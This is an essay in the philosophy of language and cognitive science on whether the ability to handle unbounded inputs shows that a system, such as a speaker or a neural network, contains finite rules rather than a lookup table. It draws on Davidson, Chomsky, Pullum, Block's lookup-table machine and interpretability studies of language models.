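# Whether Behaviour on Unbounded Inputs Shows What a Learned Model Represents

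## The question, and the difference between a table and a rule

Column addition, the method most children learn for adding numbers on paper, is a finite procedure that works on numbers of any length. Anyone who has mastered it can add two numbers that nobody has added before. People also understand sentences they have never met, and some neural networks (computer programs that learn a task from examples) correctly answer sums far longer than any in their training. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what this ability shows. Some hold that a system with it must contain a rule, meaning a finite procedure that gives the output for every input of a given kind, including new ones. Even those who agree may doubt that behaviour can show which rule the system contains. The usual rival explanation is a lookup table, which stores each whole input with its output and shares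 no processing between entries.

### Two ways to add

Suppose a machine has to add any two n-digit numbers, with leading zeros allowed. A table of answers needs one entry for every pair. There are 10^n such numbers, so the table needs 10^n × 10^n = 10^(2n) entries, which is 10,000 for two-digit numbers, a million for three-digit numbers and 10^20 for ten-digit numbers. Each extra digit makes the table a hundred times larger. *Artificial Addition*, a parable set in a world without a theory of arithmetic, describes calculators that work from such a table. Experts enter the sums by hand for numbers between zero and one hundred, so the calculators have no entry for 101 + 1.

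The school method adds from the right, one column at a time. At each column it takes two digits and a carry, which is 0 or 1, and gives a digit to write down and a new carry. To add 478 and 356, one starts with 8 + 6, writes 4 and carries 1; then 7 + 5 + 1 gives 3 and a carry of 1; then 4 + 3 + 1 gives 8, and the answer is 834. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so a list of 200 entries covers every possible column. The method repeats this step in a loop, moving one column left each time until no digits remain, and then writes down any carry left over. A table of whole answers would need only 100 entries for one-digit numbers, but for longer numbers it would be larger than the school method's list, which stays at 200 entries.

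The rule therefore contains a small table. People who add on paper usually remember 8 + 6 rather than working it out. Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues proposed that human memory organises such facts by the larger and the smaller of the two numbers, so that people search for 4 + 2 and 2 + 4 in the same way. A small scientific computer that IBM announced in 1959 also relied on a table instead of conventional adding circuits. It looked up pairs of digits in a 100-digit table in its memory, with separate logic for the carries, and programmers could make it add in another base, from 5 to 9, by changing that table. This short edit changed the answers to sums of every length, whereas editing one entry in a table of whole answers changes only that answer.

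The rest of the subject therefore depends on the contrast between storing whole inputs and reusing parts, rather than on a mistaken contrast between looking things up and calculating.

Reuse at every length is also possible because the 200 entries don't specify a column. If they did, the machine would need another 200 for each new column, and a machine that had only ever added five-digit numbers would have no entries for the sixth. The column number is an example of what He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, call a coordinate, which is a position, count or time that keeps taking new values as the input grows. A system that uses a coordinate will encounter values outside its experience in every longer input. He and Wu point out that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, never uses the position of its head on the tape. Each step depends only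 on the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, so one finite table of instructions works for tapes of every length.

A table and a rule can differ even when the number of inputs is finite. In modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock, numbers wrap round to zero when they reach a fixed size p, so there are only p² pairs to add. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the case where p is 5, which has 25 sums. A table that holds only three other sums gives no coherent answer for 2 + 4, while the rule gives 1, because 6 is one more than 5. A complete table is also possible here, and it would give the same 25 answers as the rule. But no finite table of whole answers could cover an unbounded domain (one with no longest input).

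Many systems probably use both a table and a rule. An English speaker needs something general for *walked* and a stored fact for *went*, and *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks require both. Even a network that memorises may not be a lookup table in the strict sense. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on images with scrambled labels or pixels, so that the examples had no shared structure to learn. The number of times a network had to see each example to memorise the whole set could still fall as the set grew, which would be surprising if it stored each example separately.

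### What a system might represent

The claim that a machine represents addition may be about what the machine computes, how it computes it, or what it is made of. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished these in *Vision* (1982), using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The register computes a function that maps pairs of numbers to single numbers. Marr derived this function from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition, regardless of the notation or the device. The algorithm is how the register gets from input to output. It includes a notation, such as Arabic numerals, and a series of steps, such as adding the rightmost digits and carrying. The notation matters because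 steps that are easy with Arabic numerals are awkward with Roman ones. The physical realisation is the wheels, wires or nerve cells in which the steps take place. Marr noted that a child and a cash register may use the same algorithm in very different materials.

Conversely, two systems can compute the same function by different algorithms. Such systems are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes an unexpected case in Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February, apparently reusing machinery it has for numbers. Stepping through the calendar instead would give the same answer.

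Marr did think that behaviour could bear on the algorithm, if one looks at more than correct answers. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they reach their limits or lack some piece of information. Evidence from human perception persuaded him that the brain did not use the first procedure he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed for combining the images from two eyes. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend the same approach for language models. They give the example of GPT-4, an older model, counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text, so it was not simply counting. This kind of inference depends on errors, so it becomes less useful as a system approaches perfect performance.

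### Three grades of evidence

A finite record of tests is the weakest evidence, and it is all anyone ever collects by watching a system from outside. As He and Wu put it, every finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. For example, a machine that correctly adds numbers of up to 40 digits but prints zeros for longer ones would match a perfect adder on every test within that limit.

A stronger grade would be everything the system would do on all possible inputs, including those nobody will ever try. Philosophers often argue about this complete behaviour because it rules out the objection that more testing might have helped. But a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display accepts a finite number of pairs of numbers (10^16), and a person adding by hand will eventually tire, lose their place or die. To credit either with an unbounded ability, one has to say what it would do with more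 memory, time and attention than it has. Linguists use "competence" for what a system's knowledge would allow under ideal conditions and "performance" for what the system actually does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence. A model may succeed because its training material contained the test questions, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

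The remaining grade is what we find by examining the system's internal workings. Researchers can do this with artificial networks but have mostly been unable to do it with human speakers, so the networks have become useful test cases for an old philosophical dispute.

### Trained networks and how researchers look inside them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, transforms the sum and passes the result on. During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's outputs with a target and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, across many examples. Most current language models are transformers, which take in a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each one into a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates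 each list by drawing on the others in proportion to their relevance. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can link "it" to "class". The model's basic training task is to predict the next token.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that engineers understand the hardware very well and choose the training objective themselves. But engineers do not know what procedure the finished network follows, which leaves a gap at Marr's algorithmic level.

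One common way to investigate this from outside the model is to train it on short inputs and test it on long ones. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, models learn binary addition from numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits, with an answer counting as correct only if every digit is right. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalisation. It rules out the possibility that the model only stored its training examples, but it doesn't show that the model would stay correct at every length. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on sums of at most three digits and found them correct up to 5,000 digits, where the testing stopped. They also cite the Neural GPU, a network from 2015 that handled random binary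 sums a hundred times longer than its training examples. Later tests found that it failed when a carry had to travel through many columns, which seldom happens in random sums.

Researchers use three kinds of tool to look inside a network. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a feature off the network's internal activity. An intervention is a deliberate change to that activity, made to see what it causes. A circuit is the part of a network that is causally responsible for a given behaviour, and finding one usually takes many interventions. Millière and Buckner illustrate the first two with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A probe may show that the model's activity at some layer distinguishes plural subjects from singular ones. If researchers then erase that information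 and the model starts to get verbs wrong, they have reason to think the model was using the information.

These tests correspond to two conditions that, according to Millière and Buckner, most philosophical theories set for calling an internal state a representation. The state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. In column addition, a state represents the carry if it differs depending on whether the previous column produced one, and if switching the state changes the next digit accordingly.

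A machine can hold information without using it. Even one that looks up whole answers has to hold the two numbers somewhere while it searches, and a probe could easily learn to tell from them whether their last digits add up to ten or more, though the machine never uses a carry. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts a well-known experiment in which a model did use the information it held. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

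Meeting both conditions may still not be enough, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner follow the view that a state can misrepresent only if it has the function of tracking something, which evolution or training can give it. They suggest testing for this when a model wrongly gives a plural verb to a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the probe reads "plural", shift the activity towards "singular", and see whether the model then produces the correct verb.

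There are four positions on what unbounded ability shows. Donald Davidson and Noam Chomsky argued that a finite creature able to understand endlessly many sentences must have finite rules for them. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) argues from size alone that tables of whole answers, such as the conversation machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, would become too large to exist while the number of possible inputs was still finite. W. V. Quine and Saul Kripke argued, in different ways, that behaviour never determines which rule a speaker follows, because different rules can fit everything the speaker does. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies replied that causal structure inside the speaker can determine this, so someone may have tacit knowledge of one rule and not of another that gives the same results.

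## The case that unbounded competence requires finite rules

Davidson's 1965 paper "Theories of Meaning and Learnable Languages" argues that a language human beings can learn must have only finitely many semantic primitives. These are expressions that a speaker has to learn one at a time because nothing else in the language settles what they mean. "Dog" is a primitive of English, but "the dog next door" is not, since anyone who knows the words and how they combine can work out its meaning.

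### Davidson's argument from learning

The argument concerns a speaker who has a finite life but can understand an unlimited number of sentences. If a language had infinitely many primitives, the speaker could never learn them all and would not understand sentences containing the unlearned ones, so nobody could learn the language. People do learn English, so English has finitely many primitives, and its other expressions must get their meanings from these by a finite number of rules.

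Davidson admitted that this argument rests on empirical assumptions, which Pagin (2019) quotes in full in *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work*. They are that speakers do not suddenly gain the power to intuit meanings "on no rule at all", that each new word or grammatical rule takes some finite time to learn, and that people are mortal. The second assumption needs to set a minimum time. Otherwise, if the first word took an hour, the next half an hour, the next a quarter of an hour and so on, a speaker would learn infinitely many words in two hours, although each took a finite time. If every item takes at least a time t, a speaker who lives for a time T can learn at most T/t items. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, adds the word "minimum" in brackets when quoting the passage.

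Ludwig also gives an example, adapted from Davidson, of how few rules an endless set of expressions may need. It is a fragment of French with three axioms:

- "Marie" refers to Mary.
- "Jean" refers to John.
- Putting "la mère de" in front of any referring expression gives a new expression, which refers to the mother of whatever the old one referred to.

To interpret "la mère de la mère de Marie", one starts with Mary and applies the rule for "la mère de" twice, which gives her maternal grandmother. Phrases of this kind can be arbitrarily long, and the three axioms cover them all.

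For whole sentences, Davidson borrowed a method from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for certain formal languages. A few axioms about names, verbs and connectives entail a statement of when each sentence is true. For example, they entail that "Jean dort et Marie dort" is true if and only if John is sleeping and Mary is sleeping. But Stich (1976) pointed out in *Davidson's Semantic Program* that one could also meet the demand for such statements by taking every one of them as an axiom. Davidson ruled out this infinite lookup table on the grounds of learnability, by requiring that the axioms (apart from those of logic) be finite in number.

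He then used the requirement against other philosophers' theories. If "believes that snow is white" were a single predicate with no internal structure, like "sneezes", English would contain a separate predicate for every sentence that can follow "believes that", and a speaker would have to learn each one separately. According to Pagin, Davidson rejected theories of quotation, theories of belief sentences by Quine and Israel Scheffler, and a theory of meaning by Alonzo Church, among others, on such grounds.

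Pagin now thinks the 1965 passage would fail as a proof that natural languages are compositional, although most readers have taken it as one, as Pagin once did. The argument assumes that speakers master infinitely many sentences, which nobody can observe, and that those sentences differ in meaning. If every sentence with an even number of letters meant one thing and every sentence with an odd number meant another, a language would have infinitely many sentences but only two meanings to learn.

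Even if a language could express infinitely many meanings, that would show only that its speakers can somehow compute the meaning of a new sentence. If English stayed the same except that a sentence meant the opposite whenever its verb had an even number of letters, "They shut the door" and "They close the door" would contradict each other, although "shut" and "close" are synonyms. People could learn this awkward language, but it would not be compositional.

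On Pagin's new reading, Davidson assumed compositionality rather than trying to prove it. In a 1999 reply to Pagin, Davidson wrote, "I view it as given that any theory of meaning is compositional". The 1965 argument is then about what a theory of meaning must show, namely how people could learn the language and therefore how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their parts. Ludwig keeps the stronger reading, on which Davidson inferred that languages are compositional from the fact that finite beings master them. Pagin's reading fits better with Davidson's caution about speakers' minds. Davidson said that knowing such a theory would be enough to interpret people's utterances, but he did not say that speakers know it.

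In *Davidson on Learnable Languages*, Haack (1978) objected that Davidson's requirements were too strong and that his theory of meaning had not explained how anyone learns a language. Haack preferred Quine's view, on which the limits come more from how learning works than from how languages are built. The objection has considerable merit, because a finite stock of primitives may be necessary for learning but is not sufficient. The learner still has to reach the right rules from the available evidence. Pullum, in *Theorizing About the Syntax of Human Language*, describes E. M. Gold's 1967 result that if learners cannot be sure whether the language they are hearing is finite or infinite, they can never tell from correct examples alone whether the grammar they have guessed allows too much.

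Neural networks add to the doubt. Training adjusts many weights at once, so a network doesn't finish learning one word before it begins the next, and it is unclear what T/t would count. Still, the trained network has a finite number of weights. Haack's objection counts against the claim that finite rules explain learning, but not against the weaker claim that what a learner ends up with is finite.

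### The linguists' version, and what follows from it

Linguists usually leave learning out of the argument. People know languages such as English, which have infinitely many sentences. A finite device can represent an infinite set only if it is recursive, meaning here that it contains an operation that can apply to its own output. People must therefore represent their language with a recursive device.

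*"A Running Back" and Forth* (Lobina, 2011) discusses simple grammar rules, two of which show how such a device works. One lets a sentence consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and the other lets a verb phrase consist of a verb and a sentence. "It rained" is a sentence, so "thinks it rained" is a verb phrase and "Ann thinks it rained" is a sentence. The same steps then give "Bill says Ann thinks it rained", and repeating them produces sentences of any length from two rules and a small vocabulary.

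If we grant every premise, the speaker's knowledge cannot be a finite table of whole sentences, just as no finite table of sums covers addition at every length, so it must be some finite procedure instead.

The argument establishes very little about what this procedure is like, and the procedure need not build sentences inside sentences. Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, describes a two-state machine that tosses a fair coin. On one result it prints "great-" and tosses again; on the other it prints "grandfather was a true pioneer" and stops. This loop produces infinitely many sentences with different meanings without nesting phrases. Recursion doesn't guarantee infinitely many sentences either. Pullum and Barbara Scholz (2010) constructed a grammar with a recursive rule, under which a verb phrase may consist of two verb phrases, but the grammar's vocabulary lets the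 rule apply only once. Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, reports a reply by the linguist Riny Huybregts, who distinguishes the procedure from the set of sentences it yields. A speaker might have a procedure with no limit even if only finitely many of its products ever appear in the language.

The argument also leaves open which rules a speaker has. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and two colleagues proved that two styles of grammar can describe the same sets of word strings. Pullum explains that one style starts from a symbol for "sentence" and expands it step by step into words. The other starts from the words and joins them into larger units. A speaker could therefore use either style and accept the same strings.

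Even if unbounded competence requires finite rules, it does not follow that a speaker represents those rules. The distance counter in an old car carries correctly because a peg on one wheel pushes the next wheel round. The counter follows a rule for carrying, but no part of it stores a statement of that rule. Knowledge of grammar could work the same way, or the brain could consult states that stand for nouns, verbs and phrases. The fact that a language has infinitely many sentences is equally compatible with both.

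An older argument for explicit rules would apply even to a language with only a thousand sentences. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky complained that traditional grammars rely on the intelligence of their readers. A grammar of English written in English is useful only to someone who already understands English, so it cannot explain what it is to understand English. If the grammar in a speaker's head were also a text, the speaker would need another grammar to read it, and so on without end. A procedure that a machine can carry out step by step ends this regress, because the machine does not have to understand its instructions. This is a reason to describe linguistic knowledge as a mechanism, though again it does not identify the mechanism.

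### Whether languages are infinite

The usual argument for the infinity premise is that there is no longest sentence, because putting "Mary thinks that" in front of any sentence makes a longer one. Pullum and Scholz replied that this assumes what it should prove, since somebody who believes that English has a finite number of sentences will deny that the result is always a sentence.

Pullum (2012), in *Applying Logic to the Study of Human Language Syntax*, sets out the reasoning as an induction. "Very nice" is grammatical, and adding another "very" keeps it grammatical, so for every number n a phrase with n "very"s is grammatical. The same form of argument would show that there is no limit to human age, since one year is a possible age and adding a year to a possible age gives another. It would also show that dogs have always existed, since the mother of a dog is a dog, although people domesticated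 dogs from wolves only about 15,000 years ago. We reject those arguments because we already know their conclusions are false, but we have no such independent knowledge about sentences. Checking many values of n would not help much. For example, a standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below x gives too high a figure for every x anyone has checked, up to at least 10^14, yet mathematicians have proved that it later gives too low a figure infinitely often.

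Pullum's alternative is that grammaticality fades as sentences grow, with no sharp cutoff. Many linguists will find this less natural than a rule without a limit, and they may be right, but that is a judgement about theories. Lobina answers that the burden of proof should fall equally on both sides, because it takes just as large a step to conclude that a language is finite when it seems to have no way of extending its sentences. Lobina adds that linguists adopted mathematical tools because they were useful, without promising to prove things about English as one proves things about numbers.

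Infinity entered the subject as a simplifying assumption. Kornai quotes Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which states that linguists assume infinite languages "in order to simplify the description of these languages". Chomsky thought a grammar without recursive devices would be hopelessly complicated. By 2000 the linguist Howard Lasnik was calling infinity perhaps the most fundamental property of human languages. An assumption made for convenience had become a fact for the theory to explain. Stout and Tiede (2010), in *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling*, note that some arguments now infer infinity from recursion and others infer recursion from infinity, and that using both is circular. They conclude that infinity is "not derived but a modeling choice".

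Kornai's coin-tossing machine shows that a description of an infinite language can be simpler than a description of a finite one. The average sentence it produces has six words, counting each "great-" as a word. If we allowed no more than nine "great-"s, we would lose only about one sentence in a thousand, but the machine would have to count them and would need at least ten states instead of two. Pullum cites a more general result by Walter Savitch, who proved that infinitely many finite sets of strings have infinite extensions with exponentially shorter grammars.

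However, Kornai does not think simplicity settles the matter. A rule that lets an adjective attach to any noun phrase correctly gives "big white dog", but a similar rule for "every" and "some" gives "every some dog", which the grammar would need extra machinery to exclude. Whether to allow a loop is therefore a separate decision for each construction. Kornai also argues that infinity matters less than people suppose. In information theory, which measures the average information per message, the infinite great-grandfather language carries 2 bits per sentence, while a language with only six equally likely sentences carries about 2.6. Reports that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has no recursive constructions are still disputed. If they are correct, its speakers can express in several short sentences what English puts in one.

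Langendoen (2010), in *Just how big are natural languages?*, grants that the question is open. Speakers' judgements directly establish that a finite set of sentences belongs to the language, while a grammar based on these sentences projects an infinite set. The language lies somewhere in between, and we lack an argument that the grammar does not project too much. Langendoen suggests filling this gap by asking what speakers need to be able to say, setting aside limits of time and energy. The answer might differ between communities. One community might need only k simple statements together with "not", "and" and "or". The simple statements can be true or false in 2^k combinations, and each compound statement picks out a set of these combinations, so there are 2^(2^k) different things to say. That is 256 for three simple statements and more than four billion for five. The speakers can keep combining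 statements for ever, but once they have said all of these things, they can only paraphrase them.

Langendoen's own work with Paul Postal shows the risk of relying on simplicity. In 1984 they argued that the simplest account of "and" puts no finite limit on how many sentences it can join, and so allows infinitely long sentences. English would then have more sentences than there are whole numbers. Few linguists accepted this, and those who reject infinitely long sentences must have some reason other than simplicity for doing so.

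Nefdt has proposed treating grammars as scientific models. In *Infinity and the Foundations of Linguistics*, Nefdt (2017) traces the belief in infinite languages to a misreading of the formal apparatus, which is infinite in the way arithmetic is. Population geneticists similarly use infinite populations in their models, knowing that every real population is finite. But features of a model sometimes turn out to be real. Nefdt recalls that Paul Dirac at first took the negative-energy solutions of his equations to be a mathematical by-product, then used them to predict a new particle, the positron. Nefdt concludes that Pullum and Scholz have forced defenders of infinity to give better reasons but have not shown that languages are finite.

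Pullum prefers a grammar made up of statements that are true or false of individual sentences, such as that the subject of a clause comes before the predicate. These statements stay the same whether a few sentences satisfy them or infinitely many do, so someone can attribute rules to speakers without taking a view on how many sentences there are. This considerably weakens the infinity premise as evidence of what a speaker represents. If infinity is a feature that we put into the model, it follows only that our model of the speaker must use a recursive device. To conclude that the speaker uses one too, we need evidence that this part of the model corresponds to something in the speaker's head.

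### Too many to memorise

Many people would readily drop the appeal to infinity and say only that there are too many sentences for anyone to memorise. Pagin notes that Richard Grandy suggested this in 1990, and Lobina relies on the same idea that speakers cannot store every sentence they might understand, so they must have a finite mechanical procedure. How large a table of sentences could physically be is a separate calculation.

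If the sheer number of possible sentences were enough to prove that speakers have a special recursive operation, the number of possible chess games would prove the same of chess players. There are something like 10^120 possible games of forty moves, far more than anyone could memorise. Pullum mentions chess, bridge and the writing of sonnets as cases in which people constantly produce new things without needing an infinite set. To avoid the conclusion about chess players, one would have to name a number, greater than the number of chess games and smaller than the number of sentences, at which recursion becomes necessary, and no one has given a reason to believe there is such a number.

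The objection succeeds against those who think that size makes language unique, or that it reveals the particular operation linguists have in mind. It doesn't show that a stored table could explain the ability. Chess players haven't stored 10^120 games either. They know how each piece moves and look at the current position. A machine that sorts apples by weight into "large" and "small" can sort apples it has never weighed before, using one threshold. Both abilities rest on something finite that applies to new cases, and neither gives us reason to expect phrase structure. So the argument from number supports rules only in the thin sense of finite procedures, and any further claim about them needs other evidence.

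### Competence and performance

Real speakers fall well short of understanding sentences without limit. Centre-embedding, which places one clause in the middle of another, shows this quickly:

- The rat the cat chased died.
- The rat the cat the dog bit chased died.
- The rat the cat the dog the boy owned bit chased died.

Most people manage the sentence with one embedded clause, struggle with two and give up at three. With a pencil, they can work out that the boy owned the dog, the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the rat and the rat died. The sentence is hard because the subjects come first and their verbs follow in reverse order, so a reader has to remember each subject until its verb appears. Pullum reports that Fred Karlsson searched carefully for deeply embedded sentences of this kind in actual use and found hardly any.

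Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance is meant to explain why speakers can handle only about two embeddings. On this view, their grammar allows any number, but their memory limits how many they can process. The argument from unbounded ability needs this distinction, because no speaker has ever displayed such an ability. The rival explanation, that people have a more limited rule that handles only one or two embeddings, predicts the same failures.

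Some evidence does favour the memory account. "The boy owned the dog that bit the cat that chased the rat that died" describes the same events in the same number of clauses, and people understand it easily. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of subjects waiting for a verb rather than from length or the number of clauses, as one would expect if memory were the bottleneck. People's success with a pencil is more limited evidence, because they may be solving the long sentence as a puzzle by conscious reasoning, which need not be how they understand ordinary speech.

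No system with a fixed memory can handle centre-embedding at every depth. Suppose a system has k possible internal states and reads sentences that open with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k + 1 subjects. There are more openings than states, so two different openings, with i and j subjects, must leave it in the same state. It cannot tell them apart after that, so if it correctly accepts i verbs after i subjects, it will also wrongly accept i verbs after j subjects. A brain with a fixed amount of memory is such a system, so the claim that its owner has unbounded competence is a claim about what would happen if k were larger.

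This claim is meaningful only if we can increase the memory without changing the rule. The machine that adds correctly up to forty digits and prints zeros beyond that may do so because its register is full. In that case a longer register would fix the problem, and we can reasonably call the machine an adder with too little room. If it instead contains an instruction to print zeros after forty digits, more room would change nothing. Column addition on paper is clearly limited by room, because the 200 entries for single columns stay the same when we add another sheet. Linguists cannot yet identify where grammar ends and memory begins in a brain, so the corresponding claim about speech is partly conjecture.

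A theorist can also abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on performance, which protects any rule from any evidence. The supposed limit should therefore show up in other tasks that use the same resource, and relaxing it should improve performance without further teaching. Failures that meet neither condition are better evidence of a different rule.

### Context windows and finite precision

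A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10^5,000 possible inputs of full length. That number is vast but finite, so the premise that the system handles infinitely many inputs is false of the network as it stands. The premise is also false of people, so we need a reason if we set aside a speaker's limits but not a network's.

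Some language models have a length limit built into their weights. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned a separate list of numbers for each of the 1,024 positions in its window. Position is here what He and Wu call a coordinate, and the model has no entry for position 1,025. Its weights don't determine what it would do with a longer text, because someone would first have to supply the missing entries. Crediting it with unbounded competence would therefore mean crediting it with a part it doesn't have. Many later models instead use a formula to work out the effect of position from the distance between two tokens. The formula gives a value for any distance, so the same weights yield a definite output for texts longer than the official window. That output may well be wrong, but since the weights determine it, the idealisation is as reasonable as it is for a person with extra paper.

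Computers store each number in a network with a fixed number of bits, so a network that reads its input one token at a time and carries forward 100 numbers of 16 bits each has at most 2^1,600 internal states. The argument about centre-embedding therefore applies, and the network must fail at some depth. But the bound is too large to matter in practice, so running out of states does not explain why a network fails at ten embeddings.

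Precision can matter much sooner in a network that works by averaging, as attention does. Suppose a network checks whether every symbol in a string is a 1 by testing whether their average equals 1. For a string of 10,000 symbols with a single 0, the average is 0.9999. In a common 16-bit format, the numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so the computer rounds 0.9999 to 1 and the network gives the wrong answer. With exact arithmetic, the same weights and steps would give the right answer at every length, so it seems fair to describe this as a correct procedure on imperfect hardware.

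Assuming exact arithmetic can give a network memory that the real one lacks, though. A single number with unlimited digits can hold an entire book, so a network that could read and write such digits would have unlimited memory. Extra paper is also unlimited, but a person who adds by columns already writes on paper and moves along it, and would use another sheet in the same way. The idealisation is likewise fair to a network if its existing procedure would use the added resource as it uses the resource it has. Current models are more like the person with paper when they write out intermediate steps or save notes to a file, because the context window then limits only what they can consult at one time. The ability then belongs to the model together with its notes.

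Researchers can also lengthen a network's context window and raise its numerical precision without changing its weights, then check whether its answers stay correct. For a human speaker, the equivalent change remains a thought experiment.

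## The lookup-table machine and the argument from size

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass by looking up every reply in a table, and argued that it would have no intelligence. The table covers a finite number of conversations, so the example doesn't depend on whether language is infinite. The most common reply, that the table would be too large to exist, doesn't depend on that either.

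### Block's machine

Suppose a conversation lasts an hour and the two parties take turns to type one sentence each. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. In some of them, every sentence from the second party is a reasonable reply to what came before. Block calls these sensible. (If the judge begins with "Let's see you talk nonsense", nonsense is a reasonable reply.) A large team of programmers lists all the sensible conversations and records them on tape, perhaps giving the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

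1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

This continues until the hour is up. Another version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point, so a shared opening is stored only once.

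Block thought this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's excellent moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. But Block thought the machine's basic defect was its simple processing, not its borrowing from intelligent people. He would still call it unintelligent if the same tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

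Block argues that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and possible behaviour, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. He calls this view psychologism. It allows intelligent beings to work differently from humans. Block imagines Martians who talk and trade with us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Under psychologism, many kinds of processing may be good enough for intelligence, as long as at least one kind is not.

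The thesis concerns what a system could do, so Block distinguishes a disposition from a capacity. Describing a disposition means listing what the system does for each input, while describing a capacity also involves its internal state, as in "if the system is in state s and receives input i, it produces output o". A paralysed person and someone who has decided to act stupid both lack the disposition to answer questions sensibly, but still have the capacity. A behaviourist can therefore avoid several standard counterexamples by defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block's machine has this capacity for an hour, or for any other period the programmers fix in advance. He argues that a robot could work the same way, since an intelligent being might have senses that distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a given time.

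### When the conversation goes on

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replied that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On this view the example supports a version of behaviourism, and for the purposes of psychology "there may be chaos inside". It is hard to see how the reply could rest on anything the machine types during the hour, because Block stipulates that all of it is sensible. A difference is more likely to appear afterwards, when the machine has no stored replies left and a person can carry on.

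Block considered several objections of this kind. One was that if the judge can decide during the test how long it will last, the programmers don't know how far to extend the table. Block answered that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

A better objection uses Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. With unlimited memory and attention, a person could presumably converse forever, while the table would still run out. Block agreed. But to explain what we are imagining, we have to separate a person's language mechanisms from their memory, motives and emotions, and say which of these we are changing. That is a theory about what happens inside the person, so anyone who makes the objection has accepted that internal processing matters.

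This answer is convincing, and it means that the argument from unbounded competence to rules cannot rest on behaviour alone either.

Block's opponent might try to avoid talk of mechanisms by setting aside only death from natural causes. People could then go on for ever only if they could erase old memories, because otherwise their memory would eventually fill up. Even if they could, the programmers might exploit their finite memory. If people can remember at most two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could write a thousand-year conversation and join its end to its beginning. The machine would then loop without any human judge noticing.

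Block also imagines programmers who keep adding to the tape while the machine runs, without seeing the judge's messages. This machine could go on indefinitely, but it would need new answers at every stage, whereas somebody adding numbers on paper needs only more blank sheets. Extra tape doesn't help the machine until somebody fills it in, which is a good reason to deny that the machine had an unbounded competence and only lacked room.

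### Tables too large to exist

Block roughly estimated the number of possible hour-long conversations. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences at about 10^30. If 10^15 of these make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block did not think the size mattered, because behaviourists were offering an analysis of the concept of intelligence, and a counterexample to an analysis only has to be logically possible.

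Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses arithmetic to show how quickly such tables become unmanageably large. Levesque was answering John Searle, who imagined using a book of instructions to reply to messages in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Nobody knows what Searle's book would contain, so Levesque replaced it with a book for adding. Somebody who cannot add sits in a room and receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels, with the correct sum at the end of each path. The person follows the path that matches the list and copies out the sum.

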